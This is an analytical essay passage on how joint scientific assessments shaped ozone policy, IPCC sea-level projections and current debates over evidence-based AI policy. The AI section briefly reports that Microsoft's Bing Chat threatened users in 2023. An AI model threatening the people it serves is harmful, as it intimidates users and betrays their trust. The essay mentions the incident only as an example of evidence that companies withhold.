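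Grundmann gives an example of this in *The role of expertise in governance processes*. In the 1970s, the atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone told Congress that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem might be half as big or twice as big. Industry took the uncertainty as a reason not to regulate CFCs, while the scientists campaigning against CFCs took it as a reason for precaution. No calculation could decide between these two responses. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans based on a hypothesis and model results, without measurements showing that the ozone layer had changed.

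The losses over Antarctica later changed the public image of the danger too, from a gradual "thinning" of the ozone layer to an "ozone hole", which sounds much more like an emergency. No model had predicted the hole, and scientists needed more than two years to explain it.

American campaigners and diplomats also worked hard to raise alarm about ozone. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, describes American environmentalists who were so effective in the British media that the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. He found eight articles on ozone in the *New York Times* in the weeks before the Montreal meeting and only two in the German press. He accepts that governments used the joint assessments to justify controls, but thinks public concern did more to bring the controls about.

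The evidence for that ranking is thin. A count of ten articles shows that American newspapers were more interested, but their interest could as easily be an effect of their government's position as a cause of it. Grundmann quotes Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat in the talks, who left open whether outside pressure or internal rethinking had softened the European position.

Grundmann's own interviews also contain some evidence for the other side. Robert Watson, who led the effort to write a single international ozone assessment, told him that industry dwelt on the differences between six reports that existed in the early 1980s. Once there was a joint report, industry could no longer use those differences as an excuse.

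Governments signed the treaty without scientific consensus on what caused the Antarctic losses. Scientists were much closer to agreeing that large growth in emissions would deplete ozone. Even DuPont's 1986 statement accepted that all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times their level at the time. That was enough to support a limit on growth, but it did not establish that the cut should be 50 per cent.

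### Forecasts inside the interests

The weak point in Sunstein's account is that the $3,575 billion in benefits depended on atmospheric science. The EPA took a forecast of ozone loss, estimated how much extra ultraviolet light would reach the ground and how many cancers and cataracts it would cause, and put a dollar value on them. Without that science, the analysis would have shown only the treaty's $21 billion cost. Since many of the deaths lay a century or more in the future, the result also depended on the analysts' choice of a low discount rate for harm to later generations.

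American policy in the early 1980s suggests that perceived interests do change with the forecasts. The US National Academy of Sciences reduced its estimate of eventual ozone loss from over 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. In 1982 American delegates said they would not have banned CFCs in spray cans if they had known earlier what they now knew. But by then Ronald Reagan had also become president, and his appointees disliked new regulation, so we can't say how much of the change the science caused.

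Even DuPont's commercial decision involved a forecast. Maxwell and Briscoe report that two of its scientists reviewed the evidence in the summer of 1986, using models and assumptions similar to those in the WMO's joint assessment. They found that continued growth in CFCs would cause significant ozone losses in almost every scenario, and recommended holding production at its existing level. The joint report may not have persuaded them, since they could have run similar models without it.

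In reply, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta agree that vulnerability alone may not make a government act, and that a perception of risk informed by science can. They suggest, for example, that China would more strongly favour cutting emissions if it came to see its low-lying coasts as more exposed to rising seas. Science can therefore change a country's interests, and those interests then explain what it does.

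This saves the theory but makes it harder to test. If we infer a government's perceived vulnerability from its behaviour, as I did for Britain above, the theory will fit almost any behaviour.

 A fair test has to measure what officials believed before they took a position.

A better defence of this view is that the treaty's estimated benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs. Even if the EPA's estimate had been 100 times too high, the treaty would still have been a good deal for the country, assuming the benefits shrank in proportion to the forecast. American officials needed to know that the danger was real and roughly how large, and the EPA and the Council of Economic Advisers could tell them that without an international report.

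### Why governments acted when they did

Low cost is also a poor explanation for why governments signed the treaty in 1987. DuPont had published its findings on possible substitutes in 1980, but no one had a use for them until governments looked likely to restrict CFCs. The treaty helped make the substitutes cheap enough to sell, so their later success can't have caused governments to sign it.

When governments signed the treaty in 1987, they had only a forecast that substitutes would be affordable, though it turned out to be right. Benedick told senators that the treaty imposed substantial short-term costs to prevent dangers that were still speculative. In March 1988, months after the signing, company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for key uses such as refrigeration were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

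Supporters of this view can reply that costs determine which countries are ready to act, and that those countries then act when a shock comes. The ozone hole is the obvious candidate for such a shock, but people could not see or feel it as they could a flood. It frightened them only because scientists had measured it and could explain why it mattered.

Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, think a lawsuit and its settlement brought the United States back into the international ozone talks. In 1977 Congress had told the EPA to regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" expect to endanger health by affecting the ozone layer. Some members tried to remove this duty in the early 1980s and failed, and in 1984 an environmental group sued the EPA for neglecting it. Because Congress had already set the standard of evidence, officials did not have to wait for certainty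 or a disaster.

Other countries had no such law, and many had not made their own calculations. Sunstein acknowledges that the international talks spread information about the danger and about what substitutes would cost, and alerted some governments to a problem they might otherwise have neglected.

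## The view that consensus reports delay or blunt warnings

A joint report can also leave governments less well informed than they might have been. To get dozens of scientists to agree on one text, its organisers may drop the most alarming possibilities, because scientists often disagree about those. Waiting for the report also gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Some critics therefore think that the search for agreement makes governments slower to recognise a danger.

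### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, asked whether climate scientists exaggerate, as their opponents often claim. They concluded that climate scientists tend to understate instead, because scientists want stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama".

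The main evidence for this view comes from reviews that checked old IPCC projections against later measurements. The IPCC's 2001 report projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperatures rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the projected range. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

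The record is more mixed than this list suggests. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than occurred, and the temperature predictions in the next three were about right overall. Some of the reviews used much the same data, and Brysse and colleagues accept that the reviews cover a small share of all climate projections. The evidence that reports blunt warnings is much stronger for sea level than for temperature.

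Scientists would rather miss a real effect than report one that isn't there, partly because standard statistical tests guard mainly against the second mistake. Some statisticians hardly count the first as an error. Scientists also value restraint, and those who sound emotional risk losing their colleagues' respect.

They have also seen a false alarm draw criticism. In early 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, so the cloud particles needed for the key reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010 to 2011, the Arctic did get an ozone hole, comparable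 to those over Antarctica in some years.

However, political attacks can't be the whole explanation. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, even though no industry was pressing them to.

Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures in the IPCC's report. If he is right, the report gave officials a milder picture than the scientists' own estimates. But this is one scientist's impression, and a survey of the report authors' private estimates would be better evidence.

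Brysse and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger in groups writing an assessment than in scientists working alone. But they didn't compare international groups with national ones, and a national academy's committee also has to agree on a text, so the bias may affect committees of both kinds.

A post on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, questions the whole idea. It attributes the same cases to a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning. On that account, scientists leave out a danger because they can't calculate it, and would leave out good news for the same reason.

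### The missing ice in the 2007 sea-level range

The best-known example, the West Antarctic ice sheet, fits both explanations. If the ice sheet broke up, it could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. The IPCC had relied on models in which ice sheets change slowly. In the decade before its 2007 report, scientists saw parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models implied. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many specialists reconsidered their views.

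Brysse and colleagues describe four choices the IPCC's authors had. They could use the old models and warn about their limits, or publish several rough estimates side by side. They could add up only what they knew how to calculate and label the total a probable minimum. Or they could publish that total as the projection, without forecasting changes in ice flow.

They chose the last of these. They added together the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers, the surface melting of the ice sheets and a small allowance for ice flow, assuming it would stay roughly constant for the rest of the century. This gave a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100.

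The IPCC did warn readers about the gap, saying in its summary that it could not give an upper bound and that faster ice flow might add another 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the top of the range. But someone who read only the headline numbers would have seen the top figure fall from 0.88 metres in the 2001 report to 0.59, just as scientists had more reason to worry about the ice. Several scientists complained that the range made the likely rise look too modest and gave too little weight to evidence from outside the models. Some individual estimates published soon afterwards were as high as 2 metres.

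Several of the authors have defended the decision as the best judgement possible at the time. Research on rougher methods was only just appearing, and key papers missed the IPCC's deadline, although the writing team had seen some of the results. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, think the IPCC's organisation also mattered, including how it selected members of the writing groups and how those members worked together. None of these explanations involves the government delegates who approve the summary.

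In 2013 the IPCC included an estimate for rapid ice flow, and its likely range for the highest emissions was 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. It added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could take the sea higher, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. The 2021 report gave 0.63 to 1.01 metres for very high emissions. Its summary also said that the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, while expressing low confidence in that figure. (The reports use different emissions scenarios and baseline years, so the ranges are not exactly comparable.)

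It therefore took the IPCC 14 years to give ministers a figure that individual scientists had published soon after the 2007 report, a long delay for anyone building a sea wall. Brysse and colleagues do not trace how any government used the 2007 range, so we don't know whether it led to worse decisions. We also won't know until 2100 which range was closest. The IPCC could have avoided much of the trouble by calling its 2007 total a probable minimum, which it considered doing.

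### More research and longer disputes

Better reports would not help much if the disagreement isn't about science. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that people often fight over facts when they actually disagree about values. Research on a complex problem such as climate change produces so many legitimate findings that each side can build a respectable scientific case for what it already wanted. He calls this an "excess of objectivity".

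For example, oceanographers once proposed to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean. Biologists objected that the noise might harm whales. The US National Research Council could not determine whether it would. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists as support for their objection.

Sarewitz also thinks that uncertainty grows with the political stakes, because more institutions and disciplines then examine the question. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste, scientists estimated for over a decade that between 0.1 and 1 mm of water a year seeped through the rock. Under pressure from critics, the Department of Energy drilled a tunnel and found traces of nuclear weapons tests 300 metres down, so water had apparently travelled that far in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then produced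 a combined range of 1 to 30 mm a year.

A reading of this example more favorable to research is that the early estimates, which came mostly from work sponsored by the department that wanted to build the site, may have been wrong. Officials who learned they had been too confident were better informed, even if their decision was harder. (Later attempts to repeat the tunnel measurements gave inconsistent results.) In 2002 the government moved ahead with the site anyway, which supports Sarewitz's point that politicians do not need certainty to act.

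Committees may also hide uncertainty to protect the promise that more research will remove it. Sarewitz sat on a National Research Council panel whose draft report on climate included the statement that there was "no guarantee" that research would soon reduce the uncertainty in projections. Reviewers objected, and the panel learned that the report would not be published unless it removed that language. The final version omitted the discussion and dropped the word "uncertainties" from the title.

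Sarewitz proposes settling the political argument first. He compares environmental disputes with the 2000 US presidential election in Florida, where the official margin was 537 votes and officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted. An unofficial recount later showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for judging ballots. Courts and politicians ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true count. He suggests a "quiet period" in heated environmental disputes, during which anyone making a scientific claim in public would also have to declare their values and interests.

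This seems unlikely to work between rival states, which have no shared court to settle the argument. Sarewitz's cases are mostly disputes inside the United States, where the sides at least accept the same institutions. A joint report can also reduce the number of competing facts, as Robert Watson thought the single ozone assessment did. Sarewitz calls the Montreal Protocol the most obvious candidate for a success story, but he thinks the problem was scientifically easier than most and that political conditions already favoured action.

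A dispute can grow alongside research without the research causing it. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), an article in Slate, observed that the climate controversy was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research. But governments pay for research on questions that people already dispute, and the article also blamed partisanship in Congress and the failure of the Copenhagen climate conference.

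### Demands for evidence in AI policy

The same dispute has arisen over AI, where many politicians and researchers want regulators to wait for strong evidence of harm before imposing major rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to neglect some risks and can make the missing evidence harder to collect.

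One reason is that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Effects on society are also harder to measure than a model's score on a test, and a harm that has never occurred leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

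Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for evidence with older ones. They print three statements side by side and invite readers to guess the subject of each. The statements come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer opposing action on climate change, and a 2024 letter about AI by members of Congress. They are strikingly similar, but that doesn't establish whether the AI letter was wrong, since people can ask for more evidence because they want to delay or because there isn't much.

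Their main proposal avoids this problem. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. A company that objects to a ban for lack of evidence has a weaker case against a rule requiring it to disclose what it knows. They list 15 goals for such rules, and they found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States all had substantial room to do more.

A report on AI could give ministers an excuse to wait for the next edition, but it could also show them what companies have not disclosed, so these criticisms are not an argument against joint assessments in general.

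*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct warning, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC that would compare independent models of AI risk and present an overall view. But they thought the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that wanted low estimates. An AI body would face similar pressure, since leading developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

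Even without political pressure, risk estimates might be too low. Current models cover only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the participants suggested treating many of the models' results as lower bounds. Sea-level projections had the same problem, but AI researchers have far less data. They can't check their models against past AI catastrophes because none has happened, and waiting for one would defeat the models' purpose.

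Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping several models built on different assumptions and comparing their results. Two models might predict different amounts of damage but rank the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing it, which could be enough for a decision. The workshop's claims about pressure on an AI body are still predictions.

### The complaint that speculation gains authority

Other critics worry about the opposite, that official attention makes speculative dangers look established. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in 2024 that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful", because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained that discussion of AI's added risks was "still very much based on research questions and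 hypotheticals". Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues, opposing a California AI bill, saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

These critics, all quoted by Casper and colleagues, criticized forecasts and proposed laws rather than the International AI Safety Report, but their objection could also apply to the report. It covers fraud and the loss of human control over AI in the same chapter, and opens with a list of the many countries that nominated its advisers. This may lead readers to think the evidence for both risks is equally good.

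Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by describing how the evidence differs. In their 2026 edition, they report that evidence is now robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. On loss of control, they wrote in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. Ministers may still not remember these distinctions, as the 2007 sea-level range showed.

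People on both sides of the dispute worked together on the 2026 edition. Casper, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani were in the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Bommasani was first author of one of the calls for evidence-based AI policy that Casper and colleagues criticise.

### Reporting a danger before experts agree

According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence dilemma arises because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A report that always understated danger would be as unhelpful as one that always overstated it, since both mistakes do harm. They think the dilemma is worst where scientists understand least, so they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered.

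The AI report concentrates on questions that remain especially uncertain, whereas the 2007 sea-level estimate left out the part that couldn't be calculated. The AI report can do this partly because governments do not have to agree on its wording.

The 2026 edition also uses forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The scenarios range from stagnation to faster improvement than today. Publishing them together lets the report include an extreme possibility without requiring every expert to think it likely.

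Scenarios keep a warning from being averaged away, but they do little to bring rival governments to the same view. Sarewitz's argument implies that a government that wants to regulate can cite the fastest scenario, while one that doesn't can cite stagnation. He also warned that scenarios may sharpen a dispute by making it clearer who would win and who would lose.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI needs more expert agreement. He thinks the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence better than anything else available, but that no institution gets experts to agree on what the evidence means. He wrote before the UN created its AI Panel, and later added that the panel's exact function was still unclear.

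Bommasani proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. It could set up a standing working group, invite papers aimed at resolving disagreements, and hold debates, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. NeurIPS depends on AI companies for money and participants, which is an obvious problem, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it.

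Bommasani accepts the central criticism of the IPCC, that seeking consensus favours expected outcomes and may play down extreme ones. He also notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A process that required agreement would therefore be most likely to weaken the warnings that matter most if they are true.

He suggests looking for agreement on other questions. Researchers who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe might still agree on which tests of a model are valid, or whether the computing power used to train it is a good guide to its risk. He says climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first and reached consensus only after sustained effort. Shared tests would help rival governments because they could accept the same result even if they disagreed about what it meant. Experts may not agree on the likelihood of catastrophe for years, but a survey could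 at least show ministers how many hold the alarming view.

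## Ozone, 1974 to 1992: did the assessments come before the agreement?

The treaty that limited CFCs came thirteen years after the first scientific warning about them. Scientists wrote joint reports before, during and after the negotiations, so the order of events matters for all three views.

### A warning without measurements

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could go on destroying ozone for decades. This seemed harmless because scientists thought the stratosphere held very little free chlorine. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a source. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone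 molecule, loses it in a second reaction and can then react with another ozone molecule. It can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the atmosphere, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. Molina and Rowland expected the world to lose 7 to 13 per cent of its stratospheric ozone over the next century, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992).

Molina later recalled that the two of them decided to tell policymakers and journalists as well as other scientists. The WMO issued a statement to governments in 1975, and in 1976 UNEP's governing council recognised the "potential impact" of ozone loss on mankind, as UNEP's *Ozone Layer Proceedings of Meeting of Experts* (1979) records. In March 1977 representatives of 32 countries met in Washington and adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, whose 21 points were all about research. According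 to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, a history written by the WMO and UNEP, the plan accepted that there was a potential problem of unknown size.

The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden soon began phasing out CFCs in most spray cans, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Each country made this decision on its own, and spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to replace.

### Rival reports with similar numbers

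The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives its 1976 estimate as 7.5 per cent and its 1979 estimate as 16.5 per cent. By 1984 the Academy had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent, and Reason reports that it also allowed for an increase in total ozone.

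The estimates changed so much because the models contained more than 100 chemical reactions, and laboratories kept revising the rates of the important ones. Officials who had banned spray cans in the 1970s therefore saw the forecast double and then fall sharply. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, takes this record as proof that political action came well before consensus. That fairly describes the early bans, though he gives the Academy's 1976 estimate as 15 to 18 per cent, a figure that seems to come from the later report.

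European governments had their own reports. In 1979 the British environment department published a study that questioned whether a single figure for global ozone loss meant anything. American forecasts came mostly from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air and so leave out the seasons and the differences between the tropics and the poles. The study argued that these models were far too simple to support a prediction.

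The American and British figures were similar, but the two countries disagreed about how far to trust the calculation. In June 1980 the European Commission compared the reports, using an analysis it had ordered from the atmospheric scientist Guy Brasseur. The Academy's figure was 16.5 per cent, NASA's was between 15 and 18, and three British models gave 11, 13 and 16. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) concludes that these differences were small and "of little significance".

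The Commission then accepted a five-year delay before any decision on CFCs. It relied on a British estimate that ending all emissions in 1983 instead of 1979 would raise the maximum ozone loss only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. That estimate assumes that emissions would stop completely when the delay ended, so it gives less support for waiting than it seems to. The Commission also did not expect scientists to solve the problems with the models within five years, so European governments could expect to be about as uncertain in 1985 as in 1980.

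A joint assessment already existed too. UNEP had set up a committee to follow the 1977 plan, with delegates from the main research countries and from the chemical manufacturers' association. It wrote a short assessment in late 1978 and updated it in Paris in November 1979, with American, British and Soviet delegates present. The delegates agreed that about 15 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost and that CFCs were the most likely cause of any risk. But UNEP's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980) also records "some difference of opinion between the delegates" about how much confidence the forecast deserved, so the joint text repeated the transatlantic dispute without settling it.

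Two other findings made it easier for governments to wait. According to the models, the world should already have lost 2 per cent of its ozone, but the monitoring network couldn't detect a change smaller than 3 to 6 per cent. World production of the two main CFCs had also fallen by 17 per cent between 1974 and 1978, mostly because less was used in spray cans. An official could reasonably have concluded that the problem was hypothetical and already shrinking.

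In 1980 the European Community promised not to add capacity to make the two main CFCs and to cut their use in spray cans by 30 per cent. Treaty talks opened in Stockholm in January 1982. Countries that had already restricted spray cans mostly wanted everyone else to do the same, while the Europeans mostly wanted a cap on production capacity like their own. UNEP's committee continued to advise the negotiators, and UNEP's *Report of the sixth session* (1983) lists Soviet experts among those who attended. In March 1985 the negotiators adopted the Vienna Convention, in which governments promised to protect people from the effects of ozone loss but put no limits on CFCs.

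### *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*

The best-known joint assessment, WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, came next. Its opening chapter, *Introduction and Science Summary* by Cox, Wofsy and colleagues, states that the chapters went to the printers in November and December 1985. Despite the date in its title, the WMO published the three volumes in 1986, about a year after the Vienna Convention.

The report had seven sponsors: NASA, NOAA and the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, the WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. NASA coordinated the work. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed. All the countries except Brazil were Western allies, and none of the scientists came from the Soviet Union, China or India.

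The organisers chose a chairperson for each chapter in the autumn of 1984, and small groups held more than 30 working meetings between November and the following May. Thirty-two people spent a week in July 1985 reviewing the drafts at Les Diablerets in Switzerland. Nineteen chaired chapters, eight were senior outside reviewers and five represented the sponsors. Governments had no chance to edit the wording line by line.

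One-dimensional models predicted that ozone would eventually fall by 5 to 8 per cent if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 level. Two-dimensional models, which add latitude, predicted an average loss of about 9 per cent, with 4 per cent in the tropics and 14 per cent near the poles. Cox and colleagues also describe a test in which modellers varied the chemical inputs across their full range of uncertainty. The test gave a loss of 5.7 per cent, plus or minus 5.4, with a long tail of much larger losses.

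These forecasts are well below the 15 or 16 per cent of 1979. However, the report shifted the focus to what would happen if emissions grew. The amounts of the two main CFCs in the air were rising by about 5 per cent a year. Methane and carbon dioxide were also increasing, which the models predicted would offset some of the damage. If emissions grew by up to 1.5 per cent a year, ozone loss would stay below 3 per cent for 70 years. If they grew by 3 per cent a year, the loss would reach 10 per cent in that time and still be rising fast. An official who read this would learn that the danger came from growth in emissions, and that even whether ozone rose or fell depended on what happened to other gases.

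The report also compared one-dimensional and two-dimensional results to address the British objection to simple models. It found no sign that the more realistic two-dimensional models invalidated the simpler ones "in a gross sense", and the two-dimensional models predicted slightly larger losses. British scientists contributed to this work, as did Brasseur, who had analysed the rival reports for the Commission. This is the best evidence that the joint report did something the national reports couldn't, because the 1980 dispute had been about confidence and scientists from both sides had now signed one statement about it.

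The statement was cautious. All the models underestimated the ozone above 35 km, typically by 30 to 50 per cent, and the authors wrote that this error limited confidence in any forecast. They found no significant global trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1983. They also couldn't account for all the CFC-12 in the air. They noted that they had too little information about releases from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which Soviet co-authors might have provided.

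### The hole that negotiators set aside

In October 1982, Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica measured unusually low ozone. Scientists heard about it at a symposium in Greece in 1984 but, according to NOAA's *Milestones in the History of Ozone*, recognised its significance only the next year. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, the British Antarctic Survey published a paper showing that spring ozone over its Halley station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Benedick told senators that the British team had hesitated to publish because the findings seemed too fantastic. He added that computers processing American and Japanese satellite data had missed the loss because programmers had set them to reject readings so far below the models' predictions.

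The paper appeared while *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* was nearing its final draft. The list of conclusions in the assessment's opening chapter gives the discovery two sentences, which say that recent evidence indicated a considerable decrease and that scientists were analysing it further. This was accurate, but a minister who read only that summary would hardly have noticed the most important ozone measurement of the decade.

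Benedick, who ran the American side of the treaty talks, recalls that most scientists treated the ozone hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it didn't fit the models and could have had natural causes. The case for limits therefore rested on forecasts of slow global loss. He also pointed out that the models predicted no global depletion at existing emission levels for at least twenty years. Popular accounts often credit the hole for the treaty instead. IISD says it prompted the 1987 limits, and EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* describes leaders and scientists acting quickly after the discovery.

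The dates support him on one point. Delegates at Vienna had already agreed to work towards a protocol with concrete measures when the British paper appeared, and UNEP's governing council adopted a timetable for the protocol that same month, so the discovery of the hole can't explain why governments planned to negotiate limits. It may still explain why they accepted stricter limits than most people expected, even if negotiators left it out of their arguments, since ministers read newspapers and voters were frightened.

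Formal talks on the protocol began in late 1986. In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers from several countries to Würzburg, in West Germany, to test the same possible limits in their different models and compare the results. When everyone used the same assumptions about emissions, the models largely agreed. The results also showed that it would be a mistake to limit only the two most common CFCs. The treaty that governments signed in Montreal that September covered five CFCs and the halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. The Würzburg meeting answered a question that delegates were asking during the negotiations, though it was small and technical and few histories of ozone policy give it much space.

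The Montreal Protocol required countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. No assessment had recommended a 50 per cent cut, which was a compromise between American demands for 95 per cent and much weaker European proposals. IISD cites a legal study by Hermann Ott, which found that American pressure drove Japan and the European Commission towards agreement. The joint science helped delegates decide which chemicals to control and made it harder to argue that unlimited growth was safe, but it didn't determine the size of the cut.

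### The Soviet Union, China and India

The Soviet Union had studied ozone for as long as almost any other country. It had run dozens of monitoring stations since the late 1950s. In *The Changing Ozone Layer*, Bojkov (1995) counts 44 on former Soviet territory. Soviet delegates helped write the UNEP committee's assessment in 1979, and in March 1985 the Soviet Union signed the Vienna Convention, accepting by treaty that ozone loss was a danger.

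The Soviet Union still opposed limits on CFCs when the talks began, and Benedick lists it with Japan and the European governments as an adamant opponent. Soviet planners had already scheduled new CFC factories in the five-year plan for 1986 to 1990, and a treaty that froze production at 1986 levels would have left those factories idle.

The negotiators wrote a clause to solve this problem. Article 2 of the Protocol let a country add the output of new factories to its 1986 baseline if it had started building them or signed the contracts before 16 September 1987. The factories also had to be provided for in national law before 1987 and finished by the end of 1990, and the country's annual consumption could not exceed half a kilogram per person. Few countries could use the clause other than the Soviet Union, which signed the Protocol in December 1987.

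Soviet experts had shared the science with Western colleagues for at least eight years before their government accepted limits, which it did once the treaty fitted its industrial plan. Soviet scientists were also absent from the 1985 assessment, so a country evidently didn't need authors on that report to sign the treaty. The dates suggest that the obstacle was factories rather than disbelief in the chemistry, though they don't show what Soviet ministries believed in private.

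India and China used few CFCs per person and expected to need many more as people bought refrigerators. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem" that needed a "rich man's solution". The 1987 treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply but promised them little money, and neither India nor China signed it.

In September 1989, China joined the Vienna Convention, which committed it to research and cooperation. In London in June 1990, the Protocol's members agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. China joined the Protocol only in June 1991, and India followed in June 1992.

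The evidence about ozone had also become much stronger by then, so money wasn't the only thing that had changed. But both governments could have joined the Protocol in the more than two years between the strong evidence and the fund, and neither did. China's two dates are especially useful because they show separately when it accepted the danger and when it accepted the cost.

The record suggests that scientists from China and India joined the main scientific assessments after their governments had joined the treaty. The 1994 report drew on 295 scientists from 36 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia, according to NOAA. If participation had taught the Chinese and Indian governments about the danger, we would expect it to have come before they joined the treaty.

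### From half to zero

Parson's *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* traces two alarming claims from 1985: that an ozone hole had formed over Antarctica, and that ozone had already fallen substantially worldwide. Scientists resolved both only in the year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

While delegates in Montreal negotiated their final compromises, an expedition was flying instruments over Antarctica on a converted spy plane and a DC-8. About two weeks after the signing, the expedition announced that it had found high levels of chlorine and the deepest seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988, the international Ozone Trends Panel published a review of all the measurements from the ground and the air. The panel found that ozone had fallen by small but significant amounts over the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, including North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China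 and Japan. It also attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs and halons. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The models behind the treaty had not predicted the ozone hole or the size of the ozone losses elsewhere, so they probably underestimated future losses too.

They also gave governments a new target. Benedick told the Senate committee that the natural level of chlorine over Antarctica was 0.6 parts per billion, and that no effect on ozone was visible until the level passed about 2. It had since reached 3 and was still rising. If governments held chlorine steady, the hole would keep appearing every spring. To close it, they had to bring the level back below 2. Halving CFC production wouldn't do that, because the gases last for decades and even the smaller emissions would keep adding to the total. Officials could now work backwards from a chlorine level instead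 of choosing an acceptable percentage of ozone loss, and reaching that level meant stopping almost all production.

The treaty required its members to review their controls in 1990, so UNEP began to organise expert panels in 1988. The first meeting of the parties approved the panels in Helsinki in May 1989. The 1989 scientific assessment was therefore written for the treaty's members, who needed it in time for their review. According to NOAA, much of its chapter on how strongly different gases deplete ozone and warm the climate came from a study that fifteen CFC producers sponsored and more than 50 scientists carried out.

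In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The 1991 assessment found that ozone was declining all year everywhere outside the tropics. In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments moved the deadline up to the end of 1995. They also extended the controls to more chemicals, including HCFCs, which manufacturers were using as temporary substitutes for CFCs.

| | CFCs | Halons | Carbon tetrachloride | Methyl chloroform |
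|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by end of 1999 | freeze | no limit | no limit |
| London, 1990 | end by 2000 | end by 2000 | end by 2000 | end by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | end by end of 1995 | end by end of 1993 | end by end of 1995 | end by end of 1995 |

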